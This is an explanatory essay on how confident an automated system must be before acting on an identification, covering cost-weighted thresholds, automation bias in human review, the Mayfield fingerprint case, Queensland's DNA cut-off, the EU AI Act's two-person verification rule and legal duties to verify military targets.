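| About 17 to 206 | Check first |
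| More than about 206 | Decline without checking |

A check is worth running only if its result could change the decision. Checking the address on a cheap parcel costs more than it is worth. If the parcel is very expensive, even a confirmed address would be wrong about 4 percent of the time, so the check could hardly ever justify shipping. When an error would be as harmful as a mistaken strike, an unreliable check can't make the act acceptable, and the system should decline unless a better check is available.

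Wang and colleagues tested a program based on this idea on simulated phone tasks, such as sending a message to a stored number. An agent that always acted did harm in 66.67 percent of cases, and one that checked everything it could did harm in 23.67 percent. The new program let through no harmful actions caused by a bad memory and still carried out every safe action the agent proposed. However, the test had only 600 distinct cases, so the true rate of such harmful actions could be as high as 1 in 200. Some of the agent's actions were also harmful because it had misunderstood the task from the start, an error the program wasn't designed to detect. On a different set of tasks, a simpler version let through harmful actions in 7.89 percent of cases, compared with 18.95 percent for an agent that always acted, but it completed fewer tasks (28 percent instead of 35.5 percent).

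### Disputed costs and many cases

All these thresholds depend on how heavily somebody chooses to weight each kind of error. Nobody can measure how many uncaught thieves are as bad as one innocent woman in jail for five months, and the people who choose the weights are rarely the ones harmed by the errors. Fargo's detectives saved some work by skipping a check, and Angela Lipps lost her home. Wang and colleagues want developers to document any weights they set by hand and have them audited, because a wrong ratio would shift the threshold without anyone noticing.

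However, any threshold implies a ratio between how bad the two errors are, even if the operator refuses to state one. If Dillon's "93%" had been a real probability, and the police had considered it just enough for an arrest, they would in effect have been treating a wrongful arrest as about 13 times as bad as a missed one. Stating the ratio at least lets other people dispute it. Someone who thinks that no benefit could justify a machine killing the wrong person can express that in the formula by making $C$ infinite. The threshold is then 1, which no system can reach.

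Disagreement about how bad a wrongful deletion would be often makes little difference to whether an agent should ask first. If one person considers it 1,000 times as bad as having to ask and another considers it 100,000 times as bad, their thresholds for deleting without asking are a 0.999 and a 0.99999 probability that the identification is correct. A record of 3,000 identifications without a mistake is barely enough to show that an agent meets the lower threshold, so both people should want it to ask in nearly every case.

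A threshold for each case also leaves out the number of cases. If an agent deletes a million accounts a year, each with a probability of exactly 0.9999 that it has the right account, about 100 innocent people will lose their files. In principle the formula already allows for this, because the best rule for one case is also the best rule for a million if the harms are estimated correctly and simply add up.

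But the total harm isn't always the sum of the individual harms. Copies of a program share their weaknesses, so the 100 wrongful deletions might all happen in one night, before anyone could complain. To guard against this, an operator can limit the number of deletions as well as setting a threshold, for example by making the agent stop after a certain number until someone has checked a sample. If the operator could accept only one wrongful deletion a year, the average probability would have to be 0.999999, which would take about three million error-free trials to support. It might be more sensible not to let the agent delete accounts at all.

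### The Queensland cut-off

Operators may also set a threshold to suit their staff. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (Cherifi, 2026) describes a network of 10,000 charging stations with 500 faults a day, too many for people to handle without long delays or unaffordable staffing. In a controlled test, the software resolved 78 percent of faults by itself, which would still leave staff about 110 a day. Staff time costs money and belongs in $d$. The danger is that a manager will decide how many cases the staff can handle and then pick a threshold that produces that number.

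In 2018, the state DNA laboratory in Queensland, Australia, similarly stopped routinely testing samples from most serious crimes if they contained less than 0.0088 nanograms of DNA per microliter of liquid. It reported them as "DNA insufficient for further processing". Samples with so little DNA are hard to interpret, so the rule looked cautious, but the laboratory had previously handled them by removing some of the liquid to concentrate the DNA before testing.

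The *Final Report* of a later public inquiry into the decision (Sofronoff, 2022) shows that many of these samples were usable. The laboratory had studied 1,449 of them from 2016, and 10.6 percent had produced a usable profile. An earlier internal study had found 18 percent, and in samples just below the cut-off the rate was between 30 and 50 percent. But in their paper for the police, the managers gave the "pertinent value" as 1.45 percent. That figure counted only samples that had provided new information through the national DNA database. It left out comparisons with known suspects, which matter more in many serious cases. In most sexual assault cases, for example, the man's identity is not in dispute, and the question is what happened or whether there was consent.

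The choice of figure made a large difference. If 10.6 percent of tests succeed, testing is worthwhile whenever a usable profile is worth more than about 9 times the cost of a test. If 1.45 percent succeed, the profile has to be worth more than about 69 times the cost. Testing might still be worthwhile in a murder case, and a senior investigator told the inquiry that he would be glad of a 1 percent chance. The cut-off took no account of the crime or the type of sample, although blood and semen are more promising than traces from a touched surface. Linzi Wilson-Wilde, an expert witness, described a sexual assault case in which she had only a couple of sperm heads. Her first test showed only female DNA, and she needed twelve attempts to get the man's full profile.

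Two of the laboratory's scientists, Kylie Rika and Amanda Reeves, had objected that the value of a result depends on the case. Sofronoff concluded that their manager ignored them because they were right. The managers wanted to save work and report results faster, but they never calculated how much time the change would save, and results didn't arrive faster afterwards.

The police could still ask the laboratory to test a particular sample, so in theory the rule included a form of deferral. But in its statements for court, the laboratory wrote that there was not enough DNA to analyze and didn't mention that further work might produce a profile. The police generally didn't tell prosecutors or defendants either. An innocent defendant could have missed evidence that would have cleared him because he didn't know he could ask for the test.

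The inquiry heard that about 4,000 samples a year went untested, according to Government Career's *Untested DNA tallied*. At a success rate of 10.6 percent, testing them would have produced more than 400 usable profiles a year. More than half of the faint samples the laboratory did go on to test gave a profile, though it probably chose the more promising ones.

Sofronoff found no reason to doubt the matches the laboratory had reported. He thought its failures had mostly made convictions harder to obtain, and that a wrongful conviction was possible but unlikely. He could not say how many cases had been affected. Some of the damage can be repaired, because a laboratory can retest a sample it has kept. But the backlog could take up to three years to clear, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Over 100,000 DNA evidence samples must be re-tested in Australia*. It also includes samples affected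 by the laboratory's other failures. The state has committed $170 million to improving its forensic services, according to Forensic Science Queensland's *Commissions of inquiry*.

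## Does human confirmation catch wrong identifications?

People approve some of a machine's mistakes, and they approve more when they know the machine's answer before they check. The rule for when an agent should ask a human did not account for this, because it assumed that the human always gets the answer right.

### The arithmetic of double checking

If a system acts only after a person confirms an identification, a wrong act needs two failures. The machine has to make a mistake, and the person has to agree with it:

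$$P(\text{wrong act}) = P(\text{machine errs}) \times P(\text{human agrees} \mid \text{machine errs})$$

Suppose the machine gets 1 identification in 1,000 wrong. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Who checks | Share of the machine's errors approved | Wrong acts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |
| One reviewer who sees the machine's answer | 60% | about 1 in 1,700 |
| The same, plus a second who knows both answers and approves 90% of what is left | 54% | about 1 in 1,850 |
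| One independent reviewer | 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.25% | 1 in 400,000 |

One independent reviewer catches far more wrong identifications than two who know what the others decided. A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't show what share of the machine's errors they will approve, because a face that the machine misidentifies probably looks a lot like the right one, and the reviewer may misidentify it too.

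A reviewer's mistakes also affect when an agent should ask for confirmation. In the earlier example of an agent that deletes fraudsters' accounts, the costs were 10,000 for a wrongful deletion, 100 for leaving a fraudster's account open and 1 for asking an employee. Suppose the employee approves every correct deletion and 5 percent of the wrong ones. If the agent is 99.5 percent sure, asking has an expected cost of 3.5, compared with 50 for deleting at once. If it is 50 percent sure, asking has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 10,000, or 251, compared with 50 for leaving the account alone. If the employee made no mistakes, asking would cost 1 in both cases, and the agent should ask each time.

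### Brandon Mayfield

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries, through Interpol, to help identify it. On March 19 the FBI concluded that the print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon. It actually belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, its internal watchdog, explains how the FBI made the mistake.

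The FBI's computer searched millions of fingerprints and listed 20 candidates. Daoud was not in the database, so all 20 were wrong, but Mayfield's print was extraordinarily similar to Daoud's. An examiner marked 15 points of agreement. Ten were real features of Daoud's finger that happened to match Mayfield's, at least roughly. The other five matched nothing on Daoud's finger. The print Daoud left was unclear in those places, and the examiner had apparently read into it what he could see in Mayfield's. The whole upper left part of Daoud's print didn't fit Mayfield, which the examiners put down to a separate touch, possibly by someone else.

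John Massey, a retired examiner working on contract, verified the identification, and Michael Wieners, the head of the unit, agreed. Both knew the earlier conclusion. The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office. It learned that he was Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but found nothing that tied him to the bombings.

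On April 13 the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI's examiners had not asked for their reasons when they said two days later that they were "absolutely confident". The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6 as a material witness, a status that lets a court detain someone whose testimony it may need. He denied that the print was his. The court appointed an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, who agreed with the FBI on May 19. The same day, the Spanish police announced that they had identified Daoud. Mayfield left jail on May 20, and the FBI withdrew its identification on May 24.

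Three people had confirmed the first examiner's mistake. If each independently had a 1 in 20 chance of confirming a mistake, all three would confirm only 1 mistake in 8,000. The unusual similarity of the two fingers was a shared cause of error, but the three also knew what the FBI had already decided.

Reviewers disagreed about how much this knowledge mattered. A panel of fingerprint experts assembled by the FBI thought it had "tainted" the later examinations. Wieners admitted that his respect for his two colleagues had biased him, and that he had reviewed their results without doing a full examination of his own. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence to blame the verification procedure. Massey had refused to be interviewed and left no notes, but he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, which doesn't suggest a careless check. The Inspector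 General also considered it significant that Moses, who was under no pressure from the FBI, had made the same mistake.

But Moses also knew the FBI's answer, although he was free to disagree with it. He later described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". The Spanish examiners, however, had received a chart of the FBI's 15 points and still rejected the match, so knowing an earlier answer doesn't always lead to agreement.

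The unit's record is more worrying than any one examiner's behavior. Wieners had led the unit since 2001, and in thousands of identifications he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier. Either the first examiners were nearly perfect or the verifiers were catching few of their errors.

### People checking faces

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. In a randomized experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct the system's mistakes if a correction took extra effort or if they had a favorable view of AI.

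*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested human confirmation directly on an identification task. The 129 participants saw 78 pairs of faces, for between two and ten seconds each, and first decided on their own whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, which they knew to be 92.3 percent accurate, and gave a final answer. Seeing the system's answers raised their accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 percent, which was still lower than the system's own accuracy.

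When the system was wrong, seeing its answer reduced people's accuracy by 31 to 45 percent, depending on how long the faces had been on screen. In 138 of 774 such cases, someone switched from a correct answer to the system's incorrect one, most often when they had only been guessing. These figures imply that people were right about a little under half of the pairs at first and about a quarter at the end. By this rough estimate, they approved nearly three in four of the system's mistakes, more than the 60 percent in the illustration. The researchers deliberately made the system fail on pairs that were hardest for a real program, but real errors are likely to involve hard pairs too.

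This doesn't show that confirmation makes matters worse, because participants could overrule the system in either direction, including by declaring a match it had rejected. If the system can act only when both it and the person find a match, the person can only block actions. This can prevent wrong actions, but people will also block some correct identifications.

A police facial recognition search is harder to check than a single pair of faces. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) gave 149 people two simulated searches, each with a photo of a culprit and three candidates. All the candidates were presumably innocent, and participants could answer "none of them". In one search 74 percent of participants accused somebody, and in the other 57 percent did.

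In the first search, each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. People thought the one with 98 looked most like the culprit, but they accused all three about equally often. In the second, each candidate had a randomly assigned biographical detail. Of the people who accused someone, 51 percent chose the man with a record of similar crimes, 26 percent the man who had been in prison when the crime took place, and 23 percent the man who had served in the military. The participants were untrained and many weren't paying close attention, so real investigators might do better. But Stewart and Kukucka cite tests in which professional face examiners erred about 30 percent of the time, and a government report finding that only 5 percent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed training in it.

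Showing reviewers only a system's verdict may do more harm than showing them a similarity score. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments in which only 10 percent of face pairs showed different people, just as a passport officer might see few impostors. Participants who saw only "match" or "no match" from the system were more biased towards answering "match" and more overconfident about difficult pairs than those who saw a similarity score, although the two groups were equally accurate.

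*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites research in which made-up answers from another person also biased face matching. A human verifier who knows a colleague's conclusion therefore has much the same problem as one who knows the computer's.

There is less evidence from real police work. Computer Weekly reports that the researchers Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray found a "presumption to intervene" among officers using live face recognition. The officers tended to stop the people the system flagged, even when the match was wrong.

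### Where human review works

Trained fingerprint examiners did far better in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025). In the study, 156 examiners compared pairs of prints from searches of the FBI's current database, the same kind of comparison that went wrong with Mayfield. When the prints came from different people, the examiners declared a match only 0.2 percent of the time, and one examiner made most of those mistakes. No two examiners made the same false match.

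If examiners like these reviewed the machine in the illustration, they would approve about 1 in 500 of its errors, so only 1 identification in 500,000 would lead to a wrong act. That estimate is optimistic, since the examiners were taking part in a study and may have been unusually careful. For about 30 percent of the pairs from different people, they called the comparison inconclusive or the print unusable, an option that the people in Hua and colleagues' experiment didn't have. Their caution also meant that they identified only 62.6 percent of the true matches.

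No second examiner repeated a false match, so independent review would probably have caught each one. Second examiners did repeat 15 percent of the errors in which the first examiner wrongly ruled someone out, so review is less likely to catch those.

Automation bias looks milder in medicine than in the face experiments. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found that AI advice improved performance overall. It put the rate of automation bias, meaning errors people would probably not have made without the advice, at about 7 percent. Time pressure seemed to make these errors more severe. It didn't make them more common, but the study had so few cases that it could easily have missed such an effect.

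### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. One of his sources said that officers were often only a "rubber stamp". According to an extract published by Longreads (2024), this source spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, only to check that the target was male. According to Fortune (2024), the list reportedly held up to 37,000 people at one point, and intelligence staff knew the system was right about 90 percent of the time. The sources were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts.

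The Israeli military rejects this description. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The Conversation quotes the military as saying that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target is lawful. The two accounts are partly compatible, since officers in a hurry can skip examinations that the rules require. No public record of review times establishes whether they did.

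If the sources are right, confirming that a target was male did almost nothing to verify his identity. It could expose a mistake only if the person was a woman. A list of 37,000 names that was 90 percent accurate would have included about 3,700 people by mistake. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defense think tank, suggests that any haste in these checks probably came from a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue.

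An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion forum, describes a fictional commander who is more careful but faces the same problem. An ally's AI model recommends a strike with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and his legal officer has thirty seconds to advise him. He has no procedure for this, so he improvises one, puts a question to the ally's intelligence staff, and authorizes the strike. The strike goes well, which the article attributes to luck.

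Even if the 0.94 is calibrated, 6 such strikes in 100 would hit the wrong target. If the commander approves every correct recommendation and 60 percent of the wrong ones, his approval raises the probability that the target is right only to about 0.963. If he approved only 5 percent of the wrong ones, it would rise to 0.997. He can't catch that many errors by looking at each recommendation again for ninety seconds, because he would need information that the model didn't use.

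The article proposes several procedures. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation and its confidence, and the commander repeats each element before authorizing. This ensures that he has heard the number, but it may also fix the number in his mind. Another requires a second officer to approve certain strikes, but he would add little if he heard the same recommendation. The best procedure is to ask the legal officer whether evidence held "independent of the AI" shows that the target is lawful.

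### Keeping the second opinion independent

The reviewer can record a decision before seeing the machine's answer or score. Stewart and Kukucka recommend this for face searches, with any later change also recorded. But Hua and colleagues' participants did judge first, and they still abandoned correct answers. The first answer therefore has to affect the outcome even after the reviewer sees the machine's answer. If every initial disagreement had stopped the process, participants would have caught a little under half of the system's errors, but they would also have held up about a third of its correct answers. Better-trained reviewers should hold up fewer correct answers.

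The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) describes how the FBI changed its procedures along these lines after the Mayfield case. Examiners must now record what they see in a crime-scene print before looking at anyone's known prints, which would have exposed the five imaginary points. If a case rests on a single identified print, a second examiner from another team also compares the prints without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. A supervisor picks the second examiner and supplies an unmarked photograph rather than an image of the search screen. The second examiner also receives some prints that the first excluded or found inconclusive, and so can't assume a match.

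After the change, examiners said they couldn't guess the first conclusion, and all of those interviewed had been involved in at least a few disagreements. Previously, the unit's head had never had to settle one. But this evidence comes from interviews, and the review gives no error rates from before and after the change.

People who check an identification should not be given irrelevant facts, such as a suspect's criminal record when they are comparing two faces. The random biographies in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment show why, and the blind reanalysis of Kerry Robinson's DNA evidence supports this too. In the Mayfield case, the examiners didn't know his religion or clients when they made the identification, but they knew both by the time Spain disagreed. One admitted that if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from television advertisements,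 the laboratory might have looked again more skeptically.

Some of these facts are evidence. A record of similar crimes may raise the prior odds a little, and being in prison at the time rules a suspect out. But these facts don't change how much he looks like the person in the photo. One person can compare the faces, and another can combine the result with the rest of the case, so that nobody counts the same fact twice.

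A blind test can also measure the reviewer's vigilance if it includes planted cases where the machine's answer is known to be wrong. For face searches, Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding photos of similar-looking people who died before the crime. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics center, reports on disguised tests that covered the search software as well as the examiners, which tests using ready-made pairs of prints cannot do. The software listed the right person among its top ten candidates only 41.7 percent of the time, compared with the 53.4 percent expected from the quality of the prints.

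Planted errors also reduce the number of trials needed, because the machine and the reviewer can be tested separately. By the 3/*n* rule, testing the whole system directly would take about 60,000 cases without a mistake to support a rate of at most 1 wrong act in 20,000. Tested separately, 3,000 clean trials of the machine support an error rate of at most 1 in 1,000. If the reviewer also catches all 60 planted errors, that supports a limit of 1 in 20 on the share of errors the reviewer approves. Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 20,000 from about 3,060 trials, with somewhat less confidence because both limits have to hold. This works only if the planted errors are as deceptive as the machine's real mistakes and the reviewer can't tell they are planted. For weapons, the test must also ensure that approving a decoy can't lead to a strike.

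One safeguard is to require a different kind of evidence to confirm a match, such as a phone record, which doesn't share the faults of the original photo as a second look at it would. Adam Scott's phone was in Plymouth, and Angela Lipps's bank records placed her in Tennessee. The support for this rule comes from cases like these, and no experiment has measured how many errors it would catch. It would probably have kept Mayfield out of jail, since the FBI had found nothing else to connect him with Madrid. The police would have to decide beforehand what counts as confirmation, because Mayfield's religion and his former client made investigators more suspicious of him, although neither was evidence that he had touched the bag.

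*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking reviewers to give reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of agreements. The first recommendation makes sense given the experiment with 2,784 people, because tired reviewers have a reason to agree if only disagreeing takes extra work.

### When is a proper check too slow or too expensive?

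The objection about effort has some merit. An FBI review team wanted to include decoy prints in its blind checks, but staff found them difficult and time-consuming to make. The laboratory dropped the decoys and limited blind checks mainly to cases with a single conclusion, where it thought the risk of error was highest. This compromise was reasonable, but the laboratory lost a way to measure how many errors the checkers miss.

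In the illustration, replacing a reviewer who approves 60 percent of errors with one who approves 5 percent prevents about one wrong act per 1,800 identifications. That wouldn't be worth the effort for unlocking phones, but some errors are far more expensive. Las Vegas paid Dwayne Jackson $1.5 million for his years in prison. If each wrong act cost that much, an independent check would pay for itself at up to about $825 per identification, even without counting the harm to the prisoner.

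Lack of time is rarely a good reason for police to skip another check of an identification. Nearly seven weeks passed between Mayfield's identification and his arrest, while the FBI watched him around the clock. Having one more examiner study an unmarked photograph of the fingerprint would have taken very little time by comparison.

Military planners may also have more than the last ninety seconds to check an identification. In the scenario on The Cove, allied analysts had spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. An Australian analyst could have checked the identification separately during that time, leaving the commander to confirm only that nothing had changed. The volume of targets is a harder problem. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but at an hour each it would take 18 analysts about a year. An Israeli intelligence officer quoted in The Conversation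 said that having a human review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". But an army with too few reviewers to check every target could attack fewer targets.

A Patriot crew with a minute to decide whether a missile is coming has no time to obtain evidence independent of the system. Their approval therefore adds little protection, and a commander should set the action threshold as if the machine were acting alone.

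## Can calibration and human confirmation be required by law?

A law can require people to confirm an identification, and the European Union has passed one that takes effect in December 2027. Calibration is harder to require. Very few laws state how often a system may be wrong, and regulators can only enforce error rates that someone can measure.

### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, which means naming people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The user of such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

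The rule requires the system's supplier to build the check into the product or specify a procedure for it, and requires the organization that uses the system to carry out the check.

The rule requires two reviewers, but it doesn't limit how many mistakes they may approve or require that the system's answer be hidden from them. Two reviewers who know the previous answers catch far fewer errors than two independent ones. A court might decide that "separately" forbids one reviewer from seeing the other's verdict. Until then, an agency could plausibly claim to comply whether its reviewers know the previous answers or work independently.

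An inspector could easily find a missing check, because Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log the time of each use, the database searched, the image that produced a match, and the people who verified it. But the log would not show how carefully they checked. In Brandon Mayfield's case, two FBI colleagues confirmed the first examiner's mistaken fingerprint match, so such a log would have shown that the rule was followed.

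The two-person check doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match is most likely to get someone detained in these fields. Article 26(10) still forbids police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a face search of recorded images.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Suppliers must declare the level and how they measured it, and Article 9 requires them to test against thresholds defined beforehand. In practice, the supplier picks the number. The maker of the station camera could still declare 99.9 percent accuracy, although most of the camera's flags were wrong.

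Article 13 requires instructions that describe known circumstances affecting accuracy and, where applicable, help users interpret the output. A regulator might therefore have grounds to object to a system that shows "93%" beside a face without explaining that the number is a match score. However, none of these articles requires calibration, so a system may be badly overconfident as long as its declared accuracy is true.

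These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt until their makers change the design significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A police force that installs face recognition in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years without a two-person check.

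### Arrests in the United States

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, let the case proceed. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused to give Kilmer, at this stage, the immunity that often protects officials from such suits.

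The ruling requires some evidence besides the match. It applies directly only to this case, though other judges may follow it. Nobody has yet proved that Kilmer relied on the match alone. The ruling sets no numerical threshold and leaves open what counts as corroboration, so a detective could cite a photo lineup like the one in Robert Dillon's case, even though that lineup wasn't independent of the program's match.

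Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, another wrongly arrested man, addresses this problem. It forbids the city's police to arrest anyone based only on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a photo lineup. They need independent evidence before they can hold the lineup. The settlement sets no error rate and binds only Detroit, but it requires an audit of cases since 2017 in which the police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. An audit can reveal a breach even if the person arrested never sues.

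A breach is hard to detect without an audit. Judge Meredith found "good reason" to believe that no court would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he had identified Osorio. Someone has to compare the warrant application with the police file to discover such an omission, and that may never happen if the defendant takes a plea deal, as Dwayne Jackson did. According to Osorio's complaint, the department's policy already treated matches only as leads.

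Virginia's 2022 statute limited police to facial recognition programs that had found at least 98 percent of true matches in a federal test, with little variation between demographic groups. A buyer can check the 98 percent in a published test report, but on its own it puts no limit on false matches, since a program that declared every pair of photos a match would score 100 percent. The statute also barred police from using a match to establish probable cause for a warrant. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

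### Rules for forensic laboratories

Forensic science has had similar rules for longer. The oldest is accreditation, in which outside inspectors check that a laboratory has tested its methods, trained its staff and followed its own procedures. US laboratories must be accredited to use the national DNA database. Accreditation sets no maximum error rate, and inspectors mainly see what the laboratory has recorded. They caught the falsified records in San Francisco, but accreditation didn't prevent analysts from disagreeing over Kerry Robinson's DNA evidence.

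England and Wales went further in October 2023, when a statutory code for forensic work took effect. It binds anyone who carries out the activities it lists for criminal cases, and the Forensic Science Regulator can order a laboratory that breaks it to stop work. A court can take a breach into account when weighing the evidence, though a breach isn't a crime in itself. Andrew Rennison, the regulator who investigated Adam Scott's case, had no such legal powers at the time.

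The US Justice Department forbids its own examiners to testify that their method is infallible or has a zero error rate, or to cite the number of examinations they have done as proof that they are right. Such claims were common in the early years of DNA evidence. A breach is easy to find because it appears in the trial transcript. But the rules don't require examiners to tell the jury the laboratory's false positive probability.

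### The duty to verify a target

The AI Act doesn't cover weapons. The closest equivalent is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under this article, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must take every feasible step to check that the target is a lawful military one. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Red Cross's study of customary law lists this duty among the rules that bind all countries.

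In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the law professor Aurel Sari divides the duty into four tasks. The attacker must gather information, judge how reliable it is, decide whether the law allows an attack on such a target, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one that was checked. The last task is identification. Mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but an attacker must still establish that the vehicle detected by the sensor is a launcher and not a truck.

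Article 57 doesn't specify how sure the attacker must be, and countries disagree:

| Source | Certainty required |
|---|---|
| Norway | More likely than not |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| United Kingdom | No substantial doubt |
| United States | Good-faith belief, more than mere speculation |
| Red Cross commentary | More information needed even if doubt is slight |

Only Norway's standard translates easily into a number, a probability above 50 percent. Under the action threshold formula, that cutoff implies that a wrongful strike is no worse than a missed one. Sari thinks any fixed number would be a mistake because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and on the harm a misidentification would do. That is a good argument against using one number for every attack, but an army could still set a number for each kind of attack.

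Under Denmark's manual, the intelligence behind a target should include several types of information, preferably independent ones, and an entry on an approved target list isn't enough. Israel's Supreme Court has required information to be "most thoroughly verified" before an attack on a civilian accused of taking part in hostilities. If the anonymous accounts of the Lavender system are accurate, a 20-second check that the target is male falls well short of that standard.

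A wrong strike doesn't prove a breach of Article 57, because the article requires attackers to make an effort, whatever the result. A court therefore has to reconstruct what the attacker knew. When an international tribunal judged the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, it looked for credible intelligence that military targets were there and found none. Its judgment came in 2005, more than 13 years after the shelling. With autonomous weapons, the evidence may not survive, because a munition that explodes on its target destroys any records it hasn't already transmitted.

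### Who sets the match confidence?

Sari uses two Israeli weapons to show how people and machines share the work of targeting. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, flies to an area chosen before launch and circles there, searching for radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defense radars, dives onto a radar that matches, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. People decide beforehand that such radars are lawful targets, compile the library and set how close a match must be. The Harpy then finds a particular radar that meets their standard.

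The SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by Rafael, uses a camera and software trained to recognize each type of target by its appearance. In normal use, a pilot assigns it a particular target. Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for air-defense vehicles and mobile artillery, and chooses among those it finds. People would still set the required confidence in advance. But this weapon would rely on learned visual features that a civilian truck could also have, whereas the Harpy recognizes a radar by the very signal that makes it a target.

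If the weapon is calibrated, the person who sets the required confidence level decides how many mistakes are acceptable. No treaty regulates that level. Sari warns that a weapon that adjusted its own target profiles or thresholds as it learned would start to set the standard as well as apply it.

### Can a machine verify a target?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful, a task that "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Since no one has to intervene after an autonomous weapon is launched, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says commanders must ensure in advance that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. They can realistically do this only within tight limits, so the ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people. For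 other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the area and duration of use, exclude places where civilians are present, and require human supervision.

Sari replies that when a weapon selects its own target, there is no particular target to verify at launch, and only the weapon can confirm the one it selects. A rule that reserved every part of verification for people would make all such weapons illegal, but the ICRC proposes to ban only some of them. In a shorter version of the argument, the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), he adds that the ICRC also insists on gathering and assessing information right up to an attack, which only the machine can do in this case.

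Sari is right that the machine has to identify the target after launch, but he leaves open whether it can do so well enough. That depends partly on the limits the ICRC proposes. Suppose a weapon recognizes every rocket launcher and mistakes 1 truck in 1,000 for one. In an area with 10 launchers and 10,000 trucks, it would strike about 20 vehicles, half of them trucks. With only 100 trucks, about 1 strike in 100 would hit a truck. Limiting the area to places with few trucks raises the prior odds that a vehicle is a launcher, while better recognition raises the likelihood ratio. A commander can check the area before launch even though the machine must identify the vehicle afterwards, so Sari's position and the ICRC's are more compatible than they seem.

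The area can change after launch, for example if refugees drive into it. Sari describes three ways to handle the legal questions this raises. The weapon can return control to a person, which takes time. It can make the judgment itself, though he thinks current systems can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or it can break off the attack whenever such a question arises. This last option, deferral, is the safest for civilians, but it makes the weapon much less useful, since it would have to hold its fire even if only civilian property was at risk.

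### Washington and Geneva

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which binds the Pentagon. It requires that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not formally define "appropriate", and American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. A breach would therefore be hard to prove even with full access to the records.

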